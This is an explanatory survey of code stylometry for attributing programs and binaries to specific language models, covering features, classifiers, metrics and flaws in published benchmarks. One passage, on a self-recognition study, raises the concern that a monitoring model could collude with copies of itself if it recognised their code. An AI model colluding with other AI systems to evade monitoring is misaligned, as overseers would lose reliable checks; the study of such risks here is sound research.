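# Attributing source code and binaries to the language models that wrote them

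## What attributing code to a model means

Code stylometry is the practice of inferring who or what wrote a program from measurable habits in the code, such as how its author names variables, comments functions or handles errors. Researchers developed it on human programmers, and now that language models write a great deal of software, they also use it to identify which model wrote a source file, a commit (a recorded change to a code base) or an executable program. *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists vulnerability triage, incident investigation and licensing audits as cases where it is not enough to know that a machine wrote the code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to tracing a photograph back to the camera that took it.

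### Four tasks

Detection means determining only whether a machine or a person wrote the code. *LLMSniffer* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a code snippet and returns 0 for human-written or 1 for machine-written. A lecturer who suspects that a student handed in a chatbot's solution needs only detection.

Attributing code to a model means identifying which model on a list of candidates wrote it. Suppose a company lets its programmers use four models and then finds a security flaw in one function. If it can learn which of the four wrote the function, it can check that model's other work. Guo and colleagues formalise this as a choice among K candidate models, where the input is a piece of code and the output is a number from 1 to K.

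Verification means deciding whether one suspect model wrote the code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed commercial models one solution to a programming problem at a time and asked each model whether it had generated the code. Their concern was safety, since a model that monitors other copies of itself could collude with them if it recognised their work. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, define the problem for a batch of samples. Their test must decide whether most of the batch or very little of it came from the suspect model, with two thresholds defining "most" and "very little". Using a batch combines evidence across samples, which helps because a single short function provides too little evidence to decide.

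Attributing code to a model family is less specific than naming the exact model. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) define a family as a group of related models that share an architecture and training philosophy but differ in size, capability or specialisation. They prefer family attribution because so many models now exist that naming the exact one is becoming impractical. The family is often enough. For example, an investigator who wants to ask a provider for its logs only needs to know that the code came from some Gemini model, and the provider can then identify the release number.

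### Closed and open sets

In a closed set the true author is always among the candidates. In an open set it may be none of them.

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, the classifiers that Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) trained for their largest test can only choose among the twenty models in their dataset, which the researchers list as a limitation. Their own design ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. If it receives a program by a twenty-first model, it still divides all the probability among the twenty. One of them ranks highest, possibly by a wide margin, and the output doesn't show that this answer is wrong.

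A closed set is sometimes a fair description, as in a plagiarism case where the candidates are the students in the class. Malware is different because its authors hide, yet Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro (2021), in *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries*, found that every authorship system they reviewed assumed a closed set. Language models add a further difficulty because companies keep releasing new ones, so a set that was closed when researchers trained a classifier may well be open by the time anyone uses the classifier.

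*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes several ways to handle code that none of the candidates wrote. Developers can train a classifier to output "none of the alternatives", or have it abstain when its confidence is low. They can also replace the single classification with a separate verification for each suspect, all of which may be negative. *OCEAN* (2024), a study of compiled code, describes a more radical approach from earlier work, in which a network learns to predict whether two samples share an author, regardless of who that author is. All of these approaches need a threshold, and a stricter one rejects more code from outside the candidate set but also more code that a candidate did write.

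### Why a model might have a style

A programming task specifies what the code must do but leaves other choices open, such as what names and comments to use, how to divide the work into functions, and whether to check for errors that will probably never occur. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their training data, architecture, alignment (the later training that shapes how a model responds to users) and decoding (the procedure that picks each next token from the model's probabilities). These causes are plausible but mostly unmeasured.

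Bisztray and colleagues suspect fine-tuning in particular, which is further training on selected examples and human feedback. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that presumably learned from much the same code, for a C program that prints one line. The two programs were identical except that GPT-4o included two comments, one above the print statement and one after the return statement. They hypothesize that fine-tuning on examples from different years caused the difference.

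A model's coding style also depends on the prompt. Barkhordar and Thapa collected solutions to a Python benchmark with a prompt that allowed comments without asking for them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a docstring, a short description at the head of a function, in 98% of its solutions. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, did so in 7 of 257. For two other benchmarks, the prompt asked for documentation and descriptive names, which they note makes the models' styles more alike. Part of a model's style is therefore its default behavior, which a user with a house style guide can override.

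Models' styles are also likely to overlap, because models learn from the same public code, much of it from GitHub and Stack Overflow, and can imitate many styles, including one another's. When Orel and colleagues tested family attribution, their best classifier labelled 47.6% of the samples from StarCoder, a family of open code models, as human-written. They say this is because the family was trained mostly on code that people wrote and includes several base models, which have not been fine-tuned. This fits the suspicion that much of a model's style comes from fine-tuning. The same classifier often mistook code from Google's Gemini for code from Gemma, which Google also makes.

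Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, complicates attribution further. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in English prose in *Who's Behind the Text?*. Their method matched six student models with documented teachers to their teachers' families, on 63.3% to 93.6% of the texts depending on the student. Two students of GPT models were both matched to GPT, although their base models differed. The researchers then tested widely used models with no declared teacher, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates. Of the texts by Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, 85.2% most resembled Claude's.

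That does not establish that anyone trained Kimi on Claude's output, but it does show how closed-set attribution can fail. A classifier that could choose only among those three families would attribute most of Kimi's writing to Claude. The percentages may not apply to code, which leaves less room for variation than prose. Tihanyi and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained on a web full of machine-written code will eventually converge on one style, making even families hard to tell apart.

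### Who counts as the author

"Claude wrote this" can refer to the Claude family or to one version. The docstring counts for Haiku and Opus show how much two models in the same family can differ. Style also changes between releases. Ko and colleagues trained their method on the oldest of four versions in each of five families. It identified the right family 99.7% of the time on new texts from those versions, but only 84.3% of the time on texts from the three newer versions in each family.

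The author may also be a coding agent, which is a language model given tools and instructions so that it can edit files, run tests and commit changes. Two agents built on the same model can leave different traces because their instructions differ, and an agent's maker can replace the model without changing the product's name. A classifier trained on an agent's commits may therefore learn patterns that come from the product as much as from the model.

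A person and a model may both contribute to the same code. A programmer may accept a model's function and rename half its identifiers, or write part of a function and have a model finish it. Orel and colleagues use a separate category, hybrid, for code that a person wrote and a model rewrote or completed. Their best classifier recognised 39.1% of hybrid samples and labelled 58.1% as purely machine-written. Gray and colleagues warn that a system which assumes one author per program will learn the wrong style from programs that several people wrote. *OCEAN* avoids this assumption by working on single functions, which helps only when each function has one author. Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, not the person who set the task.

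### From source text to stripped binary

The form of the code determines how much style is left to examine. Source text keeps everything its author wrote. A parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows the program's grammatical structure. This step removes layout and comments but keeps names and the order of statements.

A compiler then translates the program into machine code, which loses much more information. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that variable names and much of the information about data types are lost. Loops and conditionals become plain jumps from one instruction to another. The named fields of a data structure become constant distances in memory, according to *Behavioral Containment* (2026). Optimisation rearranges much of what remains.

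Some names can remain in the binary. A symbol table lists functions and global variables with their addresses, and debugging information, if the programmer asked the compiler for it, links the machine code to source lines and variable names. The program runs without either, and stripping the binary removes both. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes stripping as standard practice because it makes the file smaller and slows down anyone trying to work out how the program functions.

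To study a stripped binary, an analyst uses a disassembler to turn the machine code into assembly instructions and a decompiler to turn those into approximate source code, usually in something like C. The result can look like a programmer's work, but the decompiler generates the layout and the names, which are typically strings such as FUN_0013a1f0 and param_1. The original source cannot generally be recovered because, as *SoK* (2026) points out, many different source programs compile to the same machine code.

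The two one-line programs from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 illustrate the limit. They differ only in their comments, so they have the same syntax tree and compile to the same instructions under the same compiler and settings. Debugging information would still distinguish them, since the extra comment line shifts the line numbers, but after stripping, no method can tell them apart. Models that divide a task into different functions, or check for different errors, are more likely to leave differences that survive compilation and stripping.

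### Measures of performance

For a detector of machine-written files, accuracy is the share of all files that it labels correctly. Recall is the share of machine-written files that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged files that a machine wrote. The false positive rate is the share of human-written files that it flags.

Accuracy is the most common figure and the easiest to misread. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested two published detectors on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written programs. Both had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as random guessing, because they labelled almost every program machine-written. Djire found this by computing F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which was 0.00 with human-written code as the positive class. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. With machine-written code as the positive class,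 a detector that labelled every program machine-written would have an F1 of about 0.67 on the same programs. Orel and colleagues use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Verification has the same problem. In Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment, a third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 66.7% of the time. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 trials, yet its raw accuracy was between 61% and 66%. Barkhordar and Thapa instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other code. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

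Many detectors give a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a file is flagged. ROC AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because it compares one positive with one negative, it does not depend on how common positives are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it cannot be used on its own to predict how many flags will be right.

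For that one needs the base rate, the share of all examined files that really are machine-written. Call it b, and write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and N for the number of files. There are bN machine-written files, of which the detector flags rbN. There are (1 − b)N others, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

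Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written files and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that 5% of the files are machine-written. For 10,000 files the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All files | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Precision is 450 out of 925, or about 49%, so slightly more than half the flags are wrong. The detector's accuracy is 94.75%, a little below the 95% it would get by never flagging anything. If it caught every machine-written file, precision would rise only to about 51%. To reach 90% precision with the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. On a test set that is half machine-written, the same detector has a precision of about 95%.

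The formula also applies to attribution, with b as the share of the code that one particular model wrote. Tihanyi and colleagues collected 2,500 programs from each of their twenty models. Equal samples are sensible for training a classifier, but models don't contribute equally to a real code base. If a classifier recognises 90% of a model's programs and wrongly attributes 5% of all other programs to it, and the model wrote 1% of the code being examined, then the model wrote only about 15% of the programs attributed to it.

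## How coding style is measured in source code

A classifier compares programs by their features, which are numbers computed from each program, such as the share of characters that are tabs. The accuracies in this section are for telling human programmers apart.

### What the features record

Layout features are the easiest style features to measure and the easiest to remove. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used six: the frequencies of tabs, spaces and empty lines, the ratio of whitespace to other characters, whether most opening braces start a new line, and whether most indented lines begin with tabs or spaces. An automatic formatter overwrites most of a program's original layout, and a minifier removes nearly all of it.

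Lexical features describe the words of a program: its names, keywords, constants and comments. The simplest is the frequency of each word. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters or words, so the fragment "for (int i" contains the two-word runs "for (", "( int" and "int i". N-grams need no parser and work in any programming language, but they can't capture how deeply a programmer nests constructs. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied an older method, based on runs of six and seven characters, to 250 programmers. It identified the right programmer 63.42% of the time, compared with 98% for their own features. Renaming and deleting comments destroy the information in names and comments, but neither affects keywords, because the language fixes them.

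Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree. They include how often each type of node occurs, how often one type sits directly beneath another (a parent-child pair), and how deep the tree is. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, used longer pieces of the tree, called paths. A path goes from one leaf up to a shared ancestor and down to another leaf. In a function called square with a parameter x, one path runs from the function's name up to the function definition and down through the parameter to x. Short paths gave the best accuracy, which they explain by the small constructs that a programmer repeats. Reformatting code or renaming identifiers doesn't change the node types, but turning a for loop into a while loop does.

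A control-flow graph leaves out the grammar and records only which statement can run after which. A program dependence graph adds data flow by linking each statement to the statements whose results it uses. Features from these graphs include how often a programmer uses recursion, or a switch instead of a chain of ifs. Bisztray and colleagues point out that altering these features takes a change to the program's structure, not just its surface syntax. Few studies use them. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, reviewed 47 studies of programmer attribution and found that six used syntax trees and one used a program dependence graph.

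The last family is library choice, meaning which packages a program imports and which of their functions it calls. Renaming a programmer's own variables does not change these names, because the library sets them. The weakness is that the choice of library often depends on the task. A developer who moves from an Android app to a database will import different packages even if their style has not changed.

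### A worked example

Both of the following C functions add up the positive numbers in an array. Call the first one A and the second one B.

```c
/* Sum of the positive entries */
int sum_positive(int *values, int count)
{
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    {
        if (values[i] > 0)
            total += values[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

```c
int sp(int *a, int n) {
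  int s = 0;
  int i = 0;
  while (i < n) {
    s += a[i] > 0 ? a[i] : 0;
    i++;
  }
  return s;
}
```

The table counts the nodes in a simplified syntax tree for each. It omits the leaves, which hold the names, types and constants. A real parser would add more levels, such as a condition node above each comparison.

| Node type | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Function definition | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter | 2 | 2 |
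| Block | 2 | 2 |
| Declaration | 2 | 2 |
| For loop | 1 | 0 |
| While loop | 0 | 1 |
| If statement | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional expression (?:) | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison | 2 | 2 |
| Assignment | 1 | 1 |
| Increment | 1 | 1 |
| Array access | 2 | 2 |
| Return | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the thirteen counts are equal. The parent-child pairs differ much more, as this selection shows:

| Parent → child | A | B |
|---|---|---|
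| Block → return | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison → array access | 1 | 1 |
| Block → declaration | 1 | 2 |
| For loop → increment | 1 | 0 |
| Block → increment | 0 | 1 |
| If statement → assignment | 1 | 0 |
| Assignment → conditional expression | 0 | 1 |

Functions A and B contain 22 different node pairs between them, and 18 of these have different counts in the two functions. For instance, each function has one increment, but it is in the head of the loop in A and in the body in B. Replacing a node changes every pair it belongs to, which helps explain why Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found pairs to be their most informative features.

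Replacing all the names in order of appearance turns each function's name into f and its variables into v1 to v4. "values" and "a" both become v1, and "total" and "s" both become v3. Each new name occurs equally often in the two functions (v4, the loop counter, occurs five times in both), so names no longer distinguish them. The comment, brace placement and indentation still do, but running a formatter and deleting the comment removes those differences. The remaining differences are the keywords for, if and while, the ?: operator, an extra zero in B, the four node counts, the 18 pairs and the depth of the tree. The deepest array access is six levels below the function definition in A and seven in B.

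The control-flow graphs are even more alike. Both functions set two variables to zero, test the counter, branch on the sign of an entry, add one to the counter and jump back. The graphs don't show whether a loop was written with for or while. The only remaining difference is that B adds zero when the entry isn't positive, whereas A adds nothing.

One pair of functions can't establish a habit, because a programmer who usually writes for loops will sometimes write a while loop. A classifier needs several files by each candidate author to learn which choices recur.

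### From features to a name

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their files from Google Code Jam, an annual programming competition. Their main test used C++ solutions from 2014 by 250 contestants who had all solved the same nine problems. The files averaged 70 lines. The parser Joern, which can handle incomplete code, built the syntax trees with 58 node types. The layout, lexical and syntactic features came to about 120,000 numbers per file, including some 55,000 word frequencies and 45,000 parent-child pairs.

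Most of those numbers are useless or worse. A word that occurs in only one file identifies its author perfectly in the training data and never appears again. The researchers therefore ranked each feature by its information gain:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

Here A is the author, M is the feature, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With four equally likely authors, H(A) is 2 bits. If two of them always put braces on a new line and the other two never do, knowing the brace style leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the feature's gain is 1 bit. A feature that is the same for everyone has a gain of zero. For 250 equally likely authors, H(A) is about 8 bits, so it would take at least eight yes-or-no features to single out one author, and many more if the features overlap or the authors are inconsistent.

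The researchers kept only features with a gain above zero and identified 928 as the most important. Of these, 44% were syntactic, 1% were layout features and the rest were lexical. The layout share is small because there were only six layout features to begin with. Even allowing for rounding, 1% of 928 means that at least five of those six were among the 928.

Ranking features one at a time can miss pairs of features that are informative only in combination. The researchers suspect that this is why feature selection reduced accuracy from 53.91% to 39.16% with 229 Python programmers.

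The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees (which are unrelated to syntax trees). A decision tree applies a series of tests to a file's features, such as whether the file has more than a certain number of conditional expressions, and ends at the name of an author. The forest had 300 decision trees. Each was trained on its own random sample of the training files and, at each test, could choose from only a small random subset of the features. As a result, the trees make different errors, which tend to cancel out when the trees vote. The forest predicts the author with the most votes, and that author's share of the votes serves as a measure of confidence.

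The researchers tested the forest using cross-validation. They trained it on eight of each contestant's solutions, used it to predict the author of the ninth, and repeated this until every problem had been the test problem once. Because the forest was never trained on solutions to the test problem, it couldn't succeed by recognising a solution it had already seen.

| Candidates | Problems | Accuracy |
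|---|---|---|
| 250 from 2014 | Same nine for all | 95.08% |
| 250 from 2012 | Same nine for all | 96.83% |
| 250 from several years | Mixed | 98.04% |
| 1,600 from several years | Mixed | 92.83% |

The paper's abstract gives 94% accuracy for the 1,600 programmers, but its detailed results give 92.83%. Accuracy on the first group was 91.78% without feature selection. The test on the 2012 contestants used features selected on the 2014 files, so the selection had not just fitted one year's data.

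With 62 programmers, accuracy was 97.67% using all features, 96.06% using only the syntactic ones and 88.89% without them. These results don't separate the effect of structure from that of names, because the syntactic features included the text of the syntax tree's leaves, which is where the names are. The parent-child pairs probably included that text too, since 58 types of node allow only 3,364 different pairs and the researchers counted about 45,000. Better evidence for structure comes from a small test in which accuracy was still 98.89% after a commercial tool had renamed everything in the code of 20 programmers.

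The share of votes also offers a way to handle an open set. In a trial with 30 known programmers, the researchers rejected any answer with less than 15% of the votes. For 420 files by 30 other people, whose code the forest had not been trained on, no answer got more than 14.7%, so the rule rejected them all. It also rejected six of 150 files by known programmers, four of which the forest had attributed correctly. The margin was narrow, and the right threshold would have to be found again for any other group of candidates.

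### Contest code and real projects

Contest code suits this method unusually well. Everyone solves the same tasks, so differences between solutions come from the programmers, not the task. Each contestant works alone, without a house style or a reviewer, and the classifier trains and tests on the same kind of program. The shared tasks do prevent the classifier from using the problem to identify the programmer. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues got about three percentage points more accuracy on mixed problems, and think the classifier was then partly recognising the problems. Recognising the subject of the code adds little accuracy in a contest, but can account for much of it in a real project. If Alice writes the network code and Bob writes the user interface, a classifier can tell them apart by subject and will fail when they swap jobs.

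Bogomolov and colleagues measured this effect. They first showed that their own models worked on the usual data. A random forest using syntax-tree paths reached 94.8% on the same 1,600 contestants, and a neural network using paths reached 97.9% on 40 Java projects, each by a single developer. They then turned to IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool whose public history contained about 680,000 newly created methods. For each developer, they split the same methods into training and test sets in several ways, ranging from splits where the two sets could come from neighbouring folders to splits where they had to come from different top-level parts of the project.

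The network's accuracy fell from 48% to 22% as the folders moved apart, and the forest's fell from 42.2% to 19.6%. The researchers emphasise the contrast between 98% for 40 authors and 22% for 21, but the second test also used single methods instead of whole files, and its authors shared a code base. Only the fall from 48% to 22% isolates the effect of moving to another part of the project, which more than halved the accuracy.

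Style also changes with time. When Bogomolov and colleagues trained on one period of each developer's work and tested on later ones, accuracy fell to less than a third for the most distant periods. They caution that the project had changed as well as the developers. The effect looks much smaller in contests. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained on 25 contestants' files from 2012 and correctly attributed 96% (24 out of 25) of their files from 2014.

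In the largest test that Bisztray and colleagues list, Abuhamad and colleagues (2021) reached 92.3% among 8,903 programmers. They combined a random forest with a recurrent neural network, which reads code piece by piece while keeping a running summary of what came before. Their data included GitHub code and contest solutions. An earlier study by the same team had concluded that time made little difference. In *How challenging it is to identify real code authors*, Gong and Zhong (2026) object that the earlier study used contest code and left no gap between the training and test periods.

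Gong and Zhong rebuilt one of that team's recurrent networks and tested it on lines that developers added in 14,467 commits to five Apache projects. Median accuracy was on average 42.98% lower on later code than on code from the training year, and 61.89% lower on code from another project. Part of that drop comes from developers absent from the training data, whom the network could not name. Gong and Zhong kept them in the test because an investigator wouldn't know whom to remove. Some of the high scores are also misleading. In one case, a single developer had written nearly all the code in both the training and test sets, and the network scored well by naming that developer almost every time.

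They also checked 19 older style measures, including the share of comment lines, the placement of braces and the average length of variable names, on four developers who had worked on all five projects. Eighteen of the measures failed to distinguish all four developers from one another in any of the projects. This is a severe test for a single measure, and a classifier combines many, but the result suggests that no small set of habits stays unchanged as a programmer moves from one project to the next.

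Retraining helps somewhat. A method that keeps learning as new code arrives improved accuracy by 29.33% on average over time and by 18.44% across projects. For code written outside contests, *Stylometry for real world expert coders* (2024) reports a top accuracy of 69% among five authors, where guessing would give 20%.

Contest code nevertheless remains the standard test. Of the 47 studies Horváth and colleagues reviewed, 25 used code from Google Code Jam and 15 used code from GitHub. Almost none dealt with code by several authors, although Gong and Zhong report that most source files in real projects have more than one. The high accuracies in this literature therefore mostly come from an easier task than the one an investigator would face.

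### Learned encoders

A pretrained encoder learns from data what to measure, rather than relying on features chosen by a researcher. It is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, symbols or fragments of words) into vectors, which are lists of numbers. CodeBERT, a widely used encoder with 125 million adjustable parameters, learned partly by filling in hidden tokens in a large collection of code and its documentation. This training teaches it a good deal about how people write programs before anyone uses it to identify authors.

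Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, adapted CodeBERT and six other models to name programmers. For CodeBERT they took the vector that the encoder produces for a marker at the start of the input, call it h, and added a layer that computes a score for each author k. The probability of author k is then the softmax of these scores:

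p(k) = exp(w(k)·h + b(k)) / Σⱼ exp(w(j)·h + b(j))

The weights w and b start at arbitrary values, and training adjusts them and the encoder's parameters on each labelled file to raise the true author's probability. CodeBERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers cut longer files into pieces, added up each author's scores over the pieces and chose the author with the highest total. Bisztray and colleagues built their classifier for attributing code to language models in a similar way, from CodeT5, which has an encoder that processes code and a decoder that generates it. They kept only the encoder and added two layers on top.

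The encoder replaces the parser, the 120,000 hand-designed features, the selection by information gain and the random forest, but it still needs labelled examples and chooses from a closed set. It also needs more computing power. Dipongkor and colleagues used a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could process code from 1,600 programmers within an hour using 32 GB of ordinary memory.

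Dipongkor and colleagues tested their encoders on six datasets with 463 developers and found them more accurate than the neural network of Bogomolov and colleagues. To see why, they measured how similar the vectors were for files by the same author and for files by different authors. They then scored how well the two sets of similarities separated, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. On solutions from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, the encoders scored 0.666 and the older network 0.181. The comparison favoured the encoders, though, because some of the six datasets have only eight or ten files per author, and Bogomolov and colleagues had already found that their network did badly with few files per author, while their random forest did well.

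Encoders still need a reasonable amount of distinctive code. Snippets of fewer than 200 tokens contained too little style for attribution, and many errors involved exercises that lead everyone to the same solution. Dipongkor and colleagues give this as the reason accuracy on LeetCode was 64% for C++ and 94% for C#, although C++ had far more training data. A simpler explanation is that 142 people wrote the C++ solutions and only four wrote the C# ones.

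The main disadvantage of encoders compared with hand-designed features is that they are harder to interpret. With hand-designed features, an analyst can say that two files both use unusually many conditional expressions inside assignments, and a second analyst can count them. The numbers in an encoder's vector have no such meaning. Dipongkor and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each token contributed to the model's answer. They checked the estimates by removing the most important tokens, which should lower the model's confidence, and by keeping only those tokens, which should keep its confidence high.

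UniXcoder relied heavily on names and Code Llama on keywords, while CodeBERT relied on many kinds of token. Two encoders can therefore agree on an author for unrelated reasons, and the same edit to a file may mislead one but not the other. A good list of important tokens shows where in a file the evidence is, but an analyst still has to work out what habit, if any, the tokens represent, and whether it belongs to the author or to the project.

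Researchers have not settled on either approach. Of the 47 studies that Horváth and colleagues reviewed, 32 used neural networks and 23 used random forests, often in the same study. Many of the studies gave forensic work as a reason for the research, but only a few used any technique to explain their classifier's answers.

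## Classifiers trained to name the model

Research on human programmers has always been short of labelled code, because a programming contestant submits only a handful of solutions and a developer's code is mixed with other people's in shared projects. With a language model, researchers can generate as many programs as they can pay for and label each one reliably, because they know which model they prompted.

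### Making a labelled corpus

Researchers usually write a list of programming tasks and send each one to every candidate model. They discard answers that don't compile or parse, remove duplicates, and label each remaining program with the name of the model that wrote it. They then train a classifier on most of the programs and test it on the rest.

Such a corpus has the advantages of contest code, because every candidate solves the same tasks and each program has a single author. Every candidate also contributes the same number of samples.

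The same conditions make the test easier than a real investigation. The researcher knows the full list of candidates, the prompts resemble one another, no user has imposed a house style, and the programs are complete and unedited. Repetition may also make the test easier. Researchers get thousands of programs per model from a few hundred tasks by sending each task many times, so a test program may closely resemble a training program that the same model wrote for the same task.

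### C programs from eight models

Bisztray and colleagues built a corpus, LLM-AuthorBench, from 300 task templates with blanks to fill in. One template is for a C program that bubble-sorts an array, with the number of elements left blank. Another is for a program that connects to a given address and port and sends a given message. The templates could produce about 2.1 billion different prompts, of which the researchers used 4,000.

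They sent these to eight models: three from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and one each from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), Meta (Llama 3.3-70B), Alibaba (Qwen2.5-72B) and DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3). This produced 32,000 programs and cost about $350. The researchers used a compiler check to remove invalid code. They deleted only exact duplicates and kept programs that differed just in names, comments or layout, because these were some of the differences they wanted to study.

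Their classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, adds two layers to the encoder of CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters. A program passes through the classifier in this order:

1. A tokenizer splits the program into tokens and keeps the first 512.
2. Twenty-four encoder layers turn the tokens into vectors. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens.
3. The classifier takes the vector of the first token, which by now reflects the whole input, and ignores the others.
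4. A linear layer shortens this vector. Each number in its output is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input.
5. An activation function called GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without a step of this kind, two linear layers would be equivalent to one.
6. During training only, a dropout layer sets a random 20% of the numbers to zero, so that the classifier can't come to depend on a few of them.
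7. A second linear layer computes a score for each candidate, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The researchers used 80% of the programs for training. The classifier chose correctly between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o 97.56% of the time, with about 39 errors in 1,600 programs. Among five models from different companies (GPT-4.1 and the models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek), it was right 95.40% of the time. DeepSeek was the hardest to recognise, with 723 of its 800 programs attributed correctly. Accuracy on the other four works out at 96.7%. The researchers tested at most five candidate models at a time, although the corpus has eight.

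Simpler methods came close:

| Classifier | GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o | Five models | Training time, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-Authorship | 97.56% | 95.40% | 3 h 6 min |
| Longformer | 96.19% | 95.00% | 10 h 5 min |
| BERT | 94.75% | 92.65% | 1 h 25 min |
| BERT, comments removed | 91.62% | 85.45% | 1 h 21 min |
| XGBoost | 92.2% | 90.8% | 57 s |

Longformer and BERT are encoders originally developed for ordinary text, and Longformer accepts longer inputs. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Here it used hand-designed features such as node counts and function lengths, and it trained in under a minute, so most of the differences between the language models' code are not subtle. Training on only about 2,000 programs per language model would have given similar accuracy.

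Comments were the strongest single cue. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with two candidate models and 7.2 with five. The paper's conclusion gives the drop as only 2 to 3 points, which fits the two-model test but not the five-model one. None of the structural measures changed the simpler classifiers' accuracy by more than about 0.4 points. BERT still identified the right model 85% of the time without comments, so names, layout and structure together carry a good deal of information.

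### JavaScript from twenty models

Several of the same researchers then studied JavaScript, with more candidate models. For LLM-NodeJS, Tihanyi and colleagues wrote 250 server programming tasks, such as building a service that shortens web addresses and stores them in a local database. Each task has many subtasks, so a model has more choices to make than when it writes a bubble sort. The researchers sent every task ten times to each of twenty models from eight families and kept only programs that passed a syntax check, for a total of 50,000.

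Plain BERT reached 97.9% accuracy with five models from different families, so the researchers made the test harder by using five OpenAI models, and BERT's accuracy fell to 90.24%. The researchers also revised the final layers of CodeT5-Authorship, whose accuracy had begun to fall with ten or more candidate models. The new version, CodeT5-JSA, has an extra dropout layer at the start and replaces GELU with tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1.

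The results on unmodified code were as follows. The last two columns both describe CodeT5-JSA.

| Candidates | Guessing | XGBoost | Longformer | Results table | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all from OpenAI | 20% | 88.72% | 94.28% | 95.76% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 86.60% | 93.62% | 93.60% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 5% | 75.78% | 86.79% | 85.95% | 88.5% |

The paper's abstract and its results table give different results for ten and twenty candidates, possibly because of numerical precision, though the researchers don't explain the difference. They report that training with less precise numbers cut the time for twenty candidates from 958 minutes to 111 and lowered accuracy by 1 to 3%. The table lists a training time of 111 minutes, so it probably reports the lower-precision runs, while the abstract reports the slower ones. In the table, Longformer did slightly better than CodeT5-JSA with twenty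 candidates.

Among the OpenAI models, BERT confused GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, and the GPT-5 variants with one another, much more often than it confused models from different releases. Tihanyi and colleagues suspect that models from the same release went through much the same fine-tuning. These errors matter a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether the small, cheap version of a model wrote the faulty code, but not to one who needs only the family or the provider.

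The researchers argue that their classifiers rely more on structure and data flow than on surface style. To support this, they measured the similarity of programs by three models on a scale from 0 to 1. For data flow (which values depend on which), programs by the same model had an average similarity of 0.40, and programs by different models 0.19. For sequences of words, the figures were 0.25 and 0.04. These results show that the models differ in both respects, but not which difference the classifiers use. The classifiers lost only a modest amount of accuracy when trained and tested on code with shortened names, which is better evidence for the researchers' claim.

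### The same tasks in training and test

Both papers describe training on 80% of the programs and validating on the other 20%, but neither describes keeping all the programs for one task on the same side of the split. If the researchers split the programs at random, almost every validation program had very similar programs in the training set. In LLM-NodeJS, each program has nine others by the same model for the same task, and about seven of those would be in the training set. In LLM-AuthorBench, about ten such programs would be in the training set, with small changes such as a different array size.

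A classifier could then succeed by matching a test program to an answer it had already seen, without learning any habit that carries over to a new task. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had avoided this problem, usually called leakage, when attributing code to human programmers by testing on a problem that was absent from the training data. The researchers also seem to have used the validation programs to choose between designs, such as GELU or tanh, which slightly favours the chosen design.

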